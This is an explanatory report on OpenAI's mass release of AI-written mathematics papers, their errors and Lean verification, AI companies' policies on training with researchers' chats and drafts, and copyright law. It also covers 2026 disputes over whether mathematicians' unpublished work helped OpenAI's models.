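On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model to a public repository. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

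Many of the papers came with Lean code. Estimates of the share range from about a third of the results to about 45% of the papers, probably because people count different things and OpenAI has kept adding proofs. Leech and colleagues counted complete formal proofs for 42%.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, so at least 17 papers, or about 2%, had been repaired or withdrawn within four days.

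OpenAI announces withdrawals in the repository's public history file. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also describes a protocol for revising papers. In it, the company promises to keep acting on feedback from the community and offers to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. Some of the people who check the papers may benefit from that money, but OpenAI does not mention paying for individual corrections.

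A correction to one of these papers provides most of what the invented example about primes produced: a failed attempt in the original manuscript, an explanation that locates the error, and a repaired proof in the revised version. A developer could train a verifier to reject the original and accept the revision, or train a model to turn the original into the revision. A withdrawn paper provides only the failed attempt and the reason it failed, but a developer could still use these to train a verifier.

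Rivals such as Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek could also download the old and new versions of a paper from a public repository and compare them. OpenAI would still have an advantage, because it presumably has the model's original reasoning and failed attempts, and could look for where the mistake arose. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

Seventeen corrections are few compared with the roughly 5,000 verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus, but they could be valuable because they identify difficult, research-level mistakes that got past OpenAI's own review. Developers could not assume that the remaining 705 papers are correct, since a paper may have no corrections only because nobody competent has read it. A verifier trained to accept every uncorrected paper would learn to accept any errors in them.

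Other releases have produced similar material. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a program that uses language models to check papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed them. Experts still had to judge whether the program's objections were right, and they confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived revision.

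Corrections to formal statements build up in the same way. Google DeepMind's public Formal Conjectures repository collects open problems translated into Lean. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), by October 2026 the repository contained 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 fixes, each pairing a faulty translation with a better one.

No AI company appears to have said publicly that it trains on outsiders' corrections to its released proofs. The closest public example is MathErrataBench, a test that *K2-Horizon* built largely from authors' corrections. It covers 717 mathematical defects in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. A model has to find each defect, classify it, rate its severity and explain it. Nearly a third of the defects are overclaims, where a paper asserts more than it shows. The records could also be used for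 training, but *K2-Horizon* describes them as an evaluation.

Outsiders' clearest contribution to OpenAI is therefore better papers. Their work may also improve later models, but this is unproven. That possibility is part of a wider argument over whether mathematicians should help at all, and the Association for Human Mathematics has called on them to stop working with OpenAI.

### How much checking is left for people?

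Mathematicians have always relied on colleagues, usually unpaid, to find their mistakes. Leech and colleagues call the repairs to OpenAI's papers normal for research at this level. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, a human mathematician who announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, the argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal proof settled the matter only in November 2026. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that many people proved over decades, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

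OpenAI's case differs in the number of papers. A referee who spent only three days on each of the 722 manuscripts would need more than eight working years to check them all. OpenAI estimates that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* argues that referees should not have to clean up unclear AI-generated arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves.

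Formal proofs replace much of this work, because once Lean accepts a proof, referees don't need to check it for missing cases or wrong signs. Formal proofs are also becoming much faster to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November, the company could do it in 30 hours.

Somebody needs to check what has been proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false because it allows all three numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this in two lines of code. But Lean's main library still lacks many of the definitions that research mathematics uses, and a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 additional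 lines.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The remaining checks had not yet been done systematically, though the blog's author had no reason to expect them to fail.

A formal proof can also leave the accompanying paper unchecked. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that every space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it in the stricter sense calculus requires. Lean verified that there is a counterexample. However, the formal proof takes a different route from the lead paper, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*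 (2026) explains, and does not cover the further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Mathematicians can rely on the counterexample but still have to read the papers to check the published argument and the other results.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, found the same mismatch in the October release, where many written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways. They also describe most of the papers as impenetrable. They think a formalisation is valuable mainly when people can build on it. After the company Math, Inc. produced code for a theorem about packing spheres, the mathematicians already working on the theorem found it easier to discard that code and write their own with AI's help than to clean it up.

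AI can help with the remaining checks too. The team behind the *Annals* dataset translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand, reviewed the translations, and then used models to look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 translations. They also found that seven other theorems were false as published because each omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers then checked these findings themselves.

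Checking whether a proof credits earlier work is harder to automate than checking its logic. Lean can verify every step of a proof without detecting that someone else had the idea first. After OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, outside experts read the nearly 250-page paper and found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, Scientific American reported. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined the same release, for which OpenAI's records listed no gaps in the main Lean proofs.

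Formal proofs reduce the amount of checking mathematicians need to do, but the checking that remains is more specialised. A company can use Lean to check as many individual steps as it wants, so it gains little from having a mathematician confirm them. Mathematicians are more useful for noticing that a theorem has been mistranslated into Lean, that an argument is needlessly obscure or that an idea came from somebody else's paper.

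## What may AI companies do with researchers' papers, chats and drafts?

What AI companies may do with chats and unpublished drafts depends mostly on which account the researcher used. OpenAI and Google train on content from personal accounts by default, Anthropic asks each user to choose, and all three normally exclude business and university accounts. For published papers, it depends on copyright law, which protects an author's wording but not the ideas. An unpublished idea therefore has little protection beyond the company's terms and any duty of confidence. Separate contracts cover experts whom companies pay to write or grade material.

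### Personal accounts

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn it off and keep their chat history. OpenAI then promises not to train on new conversations but makes no such promise about earlier ones, so the date of an opt-out can matter, as it does in the case of the mathematician Andreas Thom.

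In March 2026, this explanation listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as the services OpenAI might train on. OpenAI has since revised it to name ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex has a second setting, "Include environments", for material from the environment it works in, such as a project's files. Opting out in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's privacy portal doesn't change that setting, so a mathematician who keeps a draft, notes and code in one project has to check both settings.

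Anthropic introduced its present system in 2025. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training on their chats, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic's help pages describe training as something users allow, but its consumer terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, permit training "unless you opt out". The permission covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so continuing an old conversation about a draft can make that conversation available for training.

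Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning the setting off also keeps earlier chats out of future training. It can't remove them from training runs that have already started or from finished models.

While Google's Keep Activity setting is on, Google may train on a user's chats, and human reviewers read some of them. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that the reviewers also suggest better responses, which the company uses to improve its models. Switching the setting off protects future chats, but the user has to delete earlier ones separately. Google treats imported chats the same way, so a researcher who moves a ChatGPT history into Gemini may give a second company permission to train on it.

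| Personal accounts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is training the default? | Yes | The user must choose; the terms allow it unless they opt out | Yes, while Keep Activity is on |
| Does opting out cover earlier chats? | No promise to exclude them | Yes, for future training | No, but the user can delete them |
| What can feedback release after an opt-out? | The whole conversation | The whole conversation | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
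| How long does the company keep chats? | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to 5 years for de-identified training data | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |

The feedback rule matters more for researchers than for most users. Suppose the mathematician in the invented case has opted out of training, but clicks "thumbs down" on the faulty proof about primes to tell OpenAI that it is wrong. OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation, including her counterexample, the repaired proof and any unpublished draft she pasted in earlier. The conversations that users rate are probably also among the most useful for training.

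Opt-outs also have safety exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has opted out. These exceptions should rarely affect number theorists but could affect cryptographers who study how to break codes.

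All three companies offer a temporary or incognito chat that they don't normally use to improve their models. For a single question about an unpublished result, using one is simpler than changing the account's settings. But if a ChatGPT user later saves a temporary chat, the account's training setting applies to it.

### Business, university and programming accounts

AI companies set stricter limits on training with organisations' data than with consumers' data. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or its university plan, Edu. Anthropic promises the same for its commercial products, and *Anthropic Privacy Update* (2025) excludes Claude for Education from the change to consumer terms. Google (2026) promises business, education and public-sector customers not to train generative models on their prompts without permission.

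Some products whose names suggest business use are exceptions. The archived terms of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* allow Google to train on content from the Starter Edition unless the user opts out, and allow human reviewers to read that content.

Researchers who write their own software often use models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude API content from training by default. Google does so for paid use. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) allow Google to use content from the free quota to improve its products, and allow reviewers to read it. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, however, free use gets the same protection as paid use.

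| Organisational accounts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and university: is training the default? | No | No | No, apart from exceptions such as Starter Edition |
| API: is training the default? | No | No | No if paid; yes if free, except in Europe |
| What happens to feedback? | API feedback is off unless the owner enables it | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation | Google does not use it to train the models behind Workspace's AI features |
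| How long does a university account keep chats? | Administrators decide | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default in the Gemini app; administrators can change this |
| How long does the API keep content? | Normally up to 30 days in logs | Normally up to 30 days | A limited period if paid |

An organisation can also waive its protection. OpenAI offers some API customers free daily use of its models if they share their inputs and outputs for training. Customers in higher usage tiers get up to a million tokens a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The account owner decides whether to share, and by sharing confirms that the organisation has the necessary permissions. If a laboratory accepts the offer, a doctoral student's draft could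 become training data without the student seeing the setting. Anthropic similarly lets organisations volunteer their coding sessions through its Development Partner Program.

A university researcher can also lose the protection by clicking a feedback button. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for feedback from commercial accounts, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the buttons. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* applies the agreement for university or business accounts to people who sign in to Codex with those accounts.

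Keeping data is different from training on it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for business customers who use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to detect attacks that spread over several requests. That requirement doesn't give Anthropic permission to train on the data. OpenAI offers some API customers an arrangement under which it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a safety system designed to preserve this arrangement.

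A court can also override a deletion promise. In its copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times obtained an order that made the company keep consumer and API content it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Edu. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still holds some user data from April to September 2025, which it says it can use only to meet legal obligations.

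### What de-identification leaves behind

De-identification removes names and other details that connect data to a person. Before using chats for training, Anthropic separates them from the user's ID, such as an e-mail address, and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data.

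None of these steps is meant to remove ideas. Suppose the mathematician in the invented case gives her name and university, then writes that 30,031 is 59 times 509 and that a prime factor will repair the proof. A filter might delete her name and university, but it would leave the factorisation and the repair, which could teach a model something about mathematics.

In a small field, an idea alone may identify its author. If only three people are working on a conjecture and one of them describes a new approach to it in a chat, the other two could work out whose chat it is. A filter for names and addresses wouldn't catch this.

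Filters don't always keep personal details from the people who read chats. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported on leaked internal documents and real prompts showing that people read ChatGPT users' chats to improve OpenAI's models. Some of the material included sensitive personal information. OpenAI's rules let authorised staff and contractors read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Even if the user has opted out, they may read it to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters.

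De-identifying a researcher's work can make it harder for her to control its use later. OpenAI normally deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user's request, but not if it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. If a company has removed the link between a proof and its author, it may be unable to find the proof when she asks for its removal, or to credit her if it turns out to be useful. Protecting her privacy therefore conflicts with crediting her, unless someone keeps a separate record of the proof's origin.

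Google says in its notice that its settings don't control the processing of chats "to create anonymized data to improve Google services". It also promises not to train its AI models on future chats when Keep Activity is off, unless the user sends feedback. Both statements can be true if the anonymised data consists of, for example, usage statistics, but the notice doesn't define the data narrowly enough to rule out mathematical content.

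### One draft, two accounts

Suppose a professor and a co-author write a paper containing a new proof idea. The professor pastes the draft into a chatbot on a personal plan, and the co-author pastes it into the same company's chatbot on a university plan. Neither has sent feedback or opted out, and the university has not agreed to share data.

| Company | The professor's copy | The co-author's copy |
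|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on it, and people may read it to improve models | May not train on it |
| Anthropic | May train on it if the professor's training setting is on | May not train on it |
| Google | May train on it, and reviewers may read it | May not train on it or have people review it without permission |

The university's agreement protects only the copy in the university's account. Even if the co-author follows every university rule, the idea could still enter training through the professor's account. However, permission to train on the draft doesn't show that a company did so.

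If the professor opts out the next day, what happens to the draft depends on the company. Anthropic must leave it out of future training, though it may remain in a run already in progress. OpenAI has promised only to exclude new conversations, so the professor should also delete the old one. Google requires deletion too, but it comes too late if a reviewer has already read the chat.

The companies expect users to have the right to share what they upload, and Google states this explicitly in its notice. Whether the professor has that right may depend on the country. Under US copyright law, one joint author can usually permit non-exclusive use of a work without asking the other. British law generally requires both to consent. Neither rule gives the co-author copyright in the proof idea itself.

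The rules also depend on where the professor stores the draft. Google promises in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* that it won't use content in Workspace services such as Google Docs to train models outside Workspace without permission. But if the professor uploads the draft to the personal Gemini app, that app's rules apply, even if the draft began in a Google Doc.

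### Copyright and mathematical ideas

Once the two researchers publish the proof, account settings no longer limit who can read it. Copyright limits copying of their text but does not give them control of the mathematics. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods, principles and discoveries from protection. The international TRIPS agreement on intellectual property also excludes "mathematical concepts as such".

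A company that copies a paper into a training set has therefore copied protected expression, and may need permission or a legal exception. If its model later uses the paper's idea in a different proof, with different wording, the authors usually have no copyright claim over that proof. Other mathematicians may still consider it a serious failing to use the idea without giving credit. The complaint that OpenAI's August 2026 results used recent ideas without proper citation is mainly about credit rather than copyright.

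The distinction between an idea and its wording is less clear for short mathematical statements. There are only a few sensible ways to write that 30,031 equals 59 times 509, and one author generally can't use copyright to monopolise them. A long explanation of why the example matters leaves more room for original wording. Copyright may therefore protect a mathematician's introduction more strongly than the central calculation.

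### Licences for papers

Authors who post a paper on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, choose a licence. The most restrictive option lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives no one else general permission to reuse it. Such a paper is free to download, but an AI company would need another legal basis to copy it for training.

Authors can instead choose a Creative Commons licence. CC BY permits commercial reuse with credit, while licences marked NC exclude commercial use. Nobody has settled how a company should credit one paper among the millions that influence a model. Licence conditions don't apply where a copyright exception already permits the copying, so even an NC licence may not stop a company from using a paper commercially.

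Publishers can sell access to the journal version of a paper for AI training if their agreements with authors give them the necessary rights. Researchers may have signed those agreements without thinking about AI. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft that included an initial payment of $10 million. Wiley expected $44 million from two AI deals and did not offer authors an opt-out, while Cambridge University Press asked authors to opt in.

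An AI company may get two versions of the same paper, by crawling the free preprint and by licensing the final article from its publisher. OpenAI says it doesn't intentionally collect material from sources known to be behind paywalls, but it does use public web pages and data from partners. Website owners can block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but an author doesn't control the settings of arXiv or a journal's website.

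### American rulings on fair use

US law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Three trial court rulings in 2025 had different results, partly because the facts differed.

In February, a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' short summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool. The tool was not a generative model. The judge gave weight to the fact that Ross was building a substitute for the product it had copied from. Ross appealed.

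In June, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but he treated the company's collection of pirated books as a separate matter and did not excuse it. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement excluded journal articles but covered books, including academic monographs, that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office.

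Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by 13 authors. He stressed that they had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their work. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many other circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing works.

This reasoning is hard to apply to research papers. Most academics don't sell their articles, so they would struggle to show lost sales. Publishers do sell licences for training, but both Alsup and Chhabria declined to count lost licence fees as the relevant kind of harm. Chhabria's argument about competing works might be more promising if AI-written papers began to replace paid journals or textbooks. None of the three cases tested that argument on mathematics papers, and trial-court rulings don't bind other courts.

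The rulings give companies a strong reason to care how they obtain papers. Alsup ruled in favour of Anthropic on training but left it open to liability for pirated copies. A company with a lawful copy of an article is in a better position than one that downloaded it from a pirate library, even if both use it in the same way.

### The European opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has rules for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright holders can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, mine lawfully accessible works unless the copyright holder has reserved that right. For online material, the holder can reserve it in a machine-readable form.

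The EU's AI Act builds on the second rule. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. It also requires them to publish summaries of their training content, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries are too general for an author to tell whether either company respected a reservation.

An author who has transferred the copyright in a paper may not be entitled to opt out, because the publisher can then decide whether to reserve mining rights or sell a licence. An author who has kept the copyright still needs a way to attach the reservation to every copy a crawler might find. Lawyers disagree about whether an ordinary sentence such as "no AI training" is machine-readable enough.

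The mining exception may not cover everything a company does with a text after collecting it. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation. The court found that song lyrics memorised in a model counted as copies and that the mining exception did not permit them. The ruling could matter for a paper that a model can reproduce closely, but it doesn't give anyone ownership of a proof technique that the model has learned.

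### Confidential referee reports

A duty of confidentiality can protect ideas that copyright does not cover. Journals normally expect referees to keep an unpublished paper's text and results private. A referee who uploads the paper to a chatbot can break that duty even if the AI company never trains on it, because the upload itself discloses the paper to an outsider.

Funders and publishers have responded with rules for referees. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health banned its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them. The publisher Elsevier told referees that year not to upload any part of a submitted manuscript to such a tool. A referee who opts out of AI training still breaks a rule like Elsevier's by uploading the manuscript. Referees should use even a university account only if the journal or funder permits it.

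A referee usually owns the copyright in the wording of their report unless they have agreed otherwise, but the journal may require everyone involved to keep the report confidential. An author who pastes it into a personal chatbot to draft a reply may therefore disclose someone else's criticism as well as their own paper. Under the AI company's terms, the report generally counts as ordinary chat content. If training is turned on, the company may have the author's permission to train on a report that the author had no right to share.

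Using public reviews discloses nothing confidential, though a developer still has to consider copyright and the website's terms. Su and colleagues could collect referees' reports in bulk because large machine-learning conferences publish many reviews online. Most mathematics journals keep their reports private, so a company that wanted a comparable collection would need access from journals or from the people who hold the reports. A journal that planned to sell access would also have to consider what it had promised its referees and authors.

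## Did unpublished mathematics entered into ChatGPT and Codex help OpenAI's models, and how could anyone tell?

No public evidence shows that unpublished mathematics from ChatGPT or Codex helped OpenAI's models solve the problems at the centre of two disputes in 2026, but OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to rule it out. In one dispute, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge kept drafts about fluid equations in Codex before OpenAI announced a major result about such equations. In the other, Andreas Thom discussed his research on groups with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced a result that relied on his published methods.

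A model could have had direct access to this work while solving the problem, or OpenAI could have used the work earlier for training. OpenAI has firmly denied direct access, but its answers about training are harder to interpret.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. A solver can win the prize by proving that this never happens when no outside force acts on the fluid, or by finding a blow-up in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of fluids without viscosity (internal friction).

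Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes their project as a private collaboration. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the two worked for almost a year, used Claude and Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, when they found a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean confirmed the proof a week later. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, known as forcing. OpenAI's model later used it too, according to Scientific American.

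*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

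OpenAI contacted the pair the next day. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on or had access to their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He published this account on 7 September, along with the pair's results. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as writing, "I do not know whether our data was used." He added that he was accusing nobody. OpenAI announced its solution about 12 hours after he published the account, according to Quanta Magazine.

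The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never tried to remove Alpöge from Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work. He had suggested that Buckmaster could rewrite OpenAI's proof as lead author, but he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that proof. He apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over such accusations, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

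Buckmaster and Bubeck give competing accounts of private conversations. Neither account, even if accurate, would show whether OpenAI trained on Buckmaster's drafts.

### What OpenAI denied

OpenAI's position on training became much firmer between 8 and 9 September.

| Date | What OpenAI said | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem | Earlier use in training |
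| 8 September | It was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but OpenAI could not rule it out | Whether this happened, and how much it helped |
| 9 September | Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training | Earlier prompts, Alpöge's prompts and other products |

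Both statements about training can be true, because the later one is narrower. The earlier statement covers anything derived from either mathematician's use of any OpenAI product, however long ago. The later one, which Smithsonian Magazine reports, citing The New York Times, covers only one person's prompts in one product since about 9 July, so it leaves out most of a project that had lasted almost a year.

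Buckmaster says progress was slow until August, so the most valuable drafts fall within the two months, and the missing months may matter less. If OpenAI's later statement is correct, his prompts about the breakthrough did not help its model. But a model could still have learned from the earlier drafts which approaches were promising and which had failed.

OpenAI did not explain in its later statement why it had become certain. It may have relied on a cut-off date for collecting user data. OpenAI separates ChatGPT conversations from users' accounts before training on them, which makes one person's contribution hard to trace. But if the company had stopped collecting user data for this model before July, it could rule out all later prompts without tracing anyone's. That would also explain why the denial goes back only two months. This is a guess, and OpenAI could confirm or correct it by publishing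 the date.

The date training began doesn't show whether unpublished mathematics helped the model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* repeats that the company began training the model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough. User data can reach a model in less time than that. Cursor, for example, has used it to produce a new version of Composer every five hours. OpenAI also kept training its model while the agents worked, and gave them a newer version before they finished.

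OpenAI probably didn't start training the model from scratch on 28 August either. The model was solving famous problems within about a week, and training a large model from scratch usually takes months. If OpenAI started with an older model's weights, the new model inherited whatever the older one had learned from users, so an investigation would have to cover both.

The denials of direct access are clearer. According to The Next Web, Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. OpenAI could support this by releasing the agents' logs. But contractors also read users' chats to improve OpenAI's models. If one had seen a draft of the pair's work, OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had accessed no user data in order to solve the problem. Nothing suggests that a contractor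 saw one.

Altman did confirm that a rumour influenced OpenAI, which tried the problems because it had heard that Anthropic's models had solved one. Knowing that a problem is solvable helps a company decide where to spend its computing budget, and OpenAI's executives told reporters that this solution cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone else's agents to find it. Even if no model ever received any part of the pair's drafts, their work thus helped to start OpenAI's effort.

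### Thom and the non-sofic group

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. OpenAI's August 2026 release included a construction of a group that is not.

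On 4 August the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest pointed out that the proof relied on work by its researcher Gábor Kun, including a joint result with Thom. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Thom (2026) recalls being astonished and pleased. He had always hoped that this theory would have significant applications, but had not found the right setting. He objected when OpenAI's announcement described a decade without progress, because the proof depended on a 2019 paper. Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher, largely agreed, and the company changed the text.

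Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing problems related to the Kun–Thom approach with ChatGPT. Other mathematicians considered that approach less promising than one based on quantum games. Thom therefore also asked Sellke and Bubeck whether the conversations had been part of the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. Sellke's complete answer to this part of the email was: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

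At first, Thom returned to his research. He reasoned that the techniques were public, so their appearance in the proof was not evidence that his chats had helped. He still held that view after reading OpenAI's statement on Buckmaster and Alpöge, but the statement changed his mind about Sellke's reply. In it, OpenAI distinguished direct access from training, as Thom had in his questions five weeks earlier. He could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or only direct access, and he called the reply materially misleading.

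Sellke may have had good reasons for denying both. For example, OpenAI might have finished collecting data for the model before Thom's conversations. But Thom can't tell from a one-line answer whether Sellke checked or just assumed.

Thom turned off training on 29 June, about a month before the result became public. Because the opt-out covers only new conversations, it should protect his chats from July but not those from the preceding months. The available accounts don't include when OpenAI stopped adding data to the model that found the proof, so it is unclear whether even his earlier chats could have been in its training data.

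By 10 September OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports that The Verge did not get a prompt comment from OpenAI either. No independent inquiry into either dispute appears to have taken place.

### Why a similar method proves little

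A similar method is evidence of influence only if it would have been less likely without the influence. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of the similarity with influence ÷ chance without it)*

The more a model could have learned from published papers, the weaker a similar proof is as evidence that a mathematician's private chats helped it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the chats helped. If the model would use a similar method 90% of the time with the chats and 60% of the time without them, the similarity raises the estimate only to about 7%. If it would use the method just 15% of the time without the chats, the estimate rises to about 24%.

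In the Navier–Stokes case, Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else doing so. However, the official problem explicitly allows it, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published work on forcing, and OpenAI assigned agents to every version of the problem. For the Euler equations, OpenAI's agents found a blow-up without an outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge did not yet have, so the agents can't have copied that whole proof from the pair's drafts. They could still have benefited from a smaller idea.

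The similarity is somewhat more informative in Thom's case, because specialists favoured another approach. But only successful proofs are made public, so if a model tries 50 approaches and only the Kun–Thom approach works, the published proof will use it regardless of which approach specialists favoured. Thom writes that the crucial step is a clever use of his published theorem and needs no new techniques.

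An unpublished detail that someone else would be unlikely to choose would be much stronger evidence. In the invented case about primes, a later model could have learned the counterexample 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 59 × 509 almost anywhere, because textbooks often use it. It would be more surprising if the mathematician had privately used 3 × 7 × 41 + 1 = 862 = 2 × 431 and a later model used the same three primes. A shared mistake or an odd definition could be equally revealing. Neither Buckmaster nor Thom has publicly identified such a detail in OpenAI's proofs.

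### Searching OpenAI's records

The most direct test is an audit of provenance records, which show where training data came from and on what terms. An auditor would need to follow the data from the mathematicians' accounts to the finished model:

1. Find out which products and plans the mathematicians used, and what their training settings were on each date.
2. Search the collected training data for their text, including close paraphrases.
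3. Trace anything OpenAI made from that text, such as graded examples, rewritten solutions and reward models.
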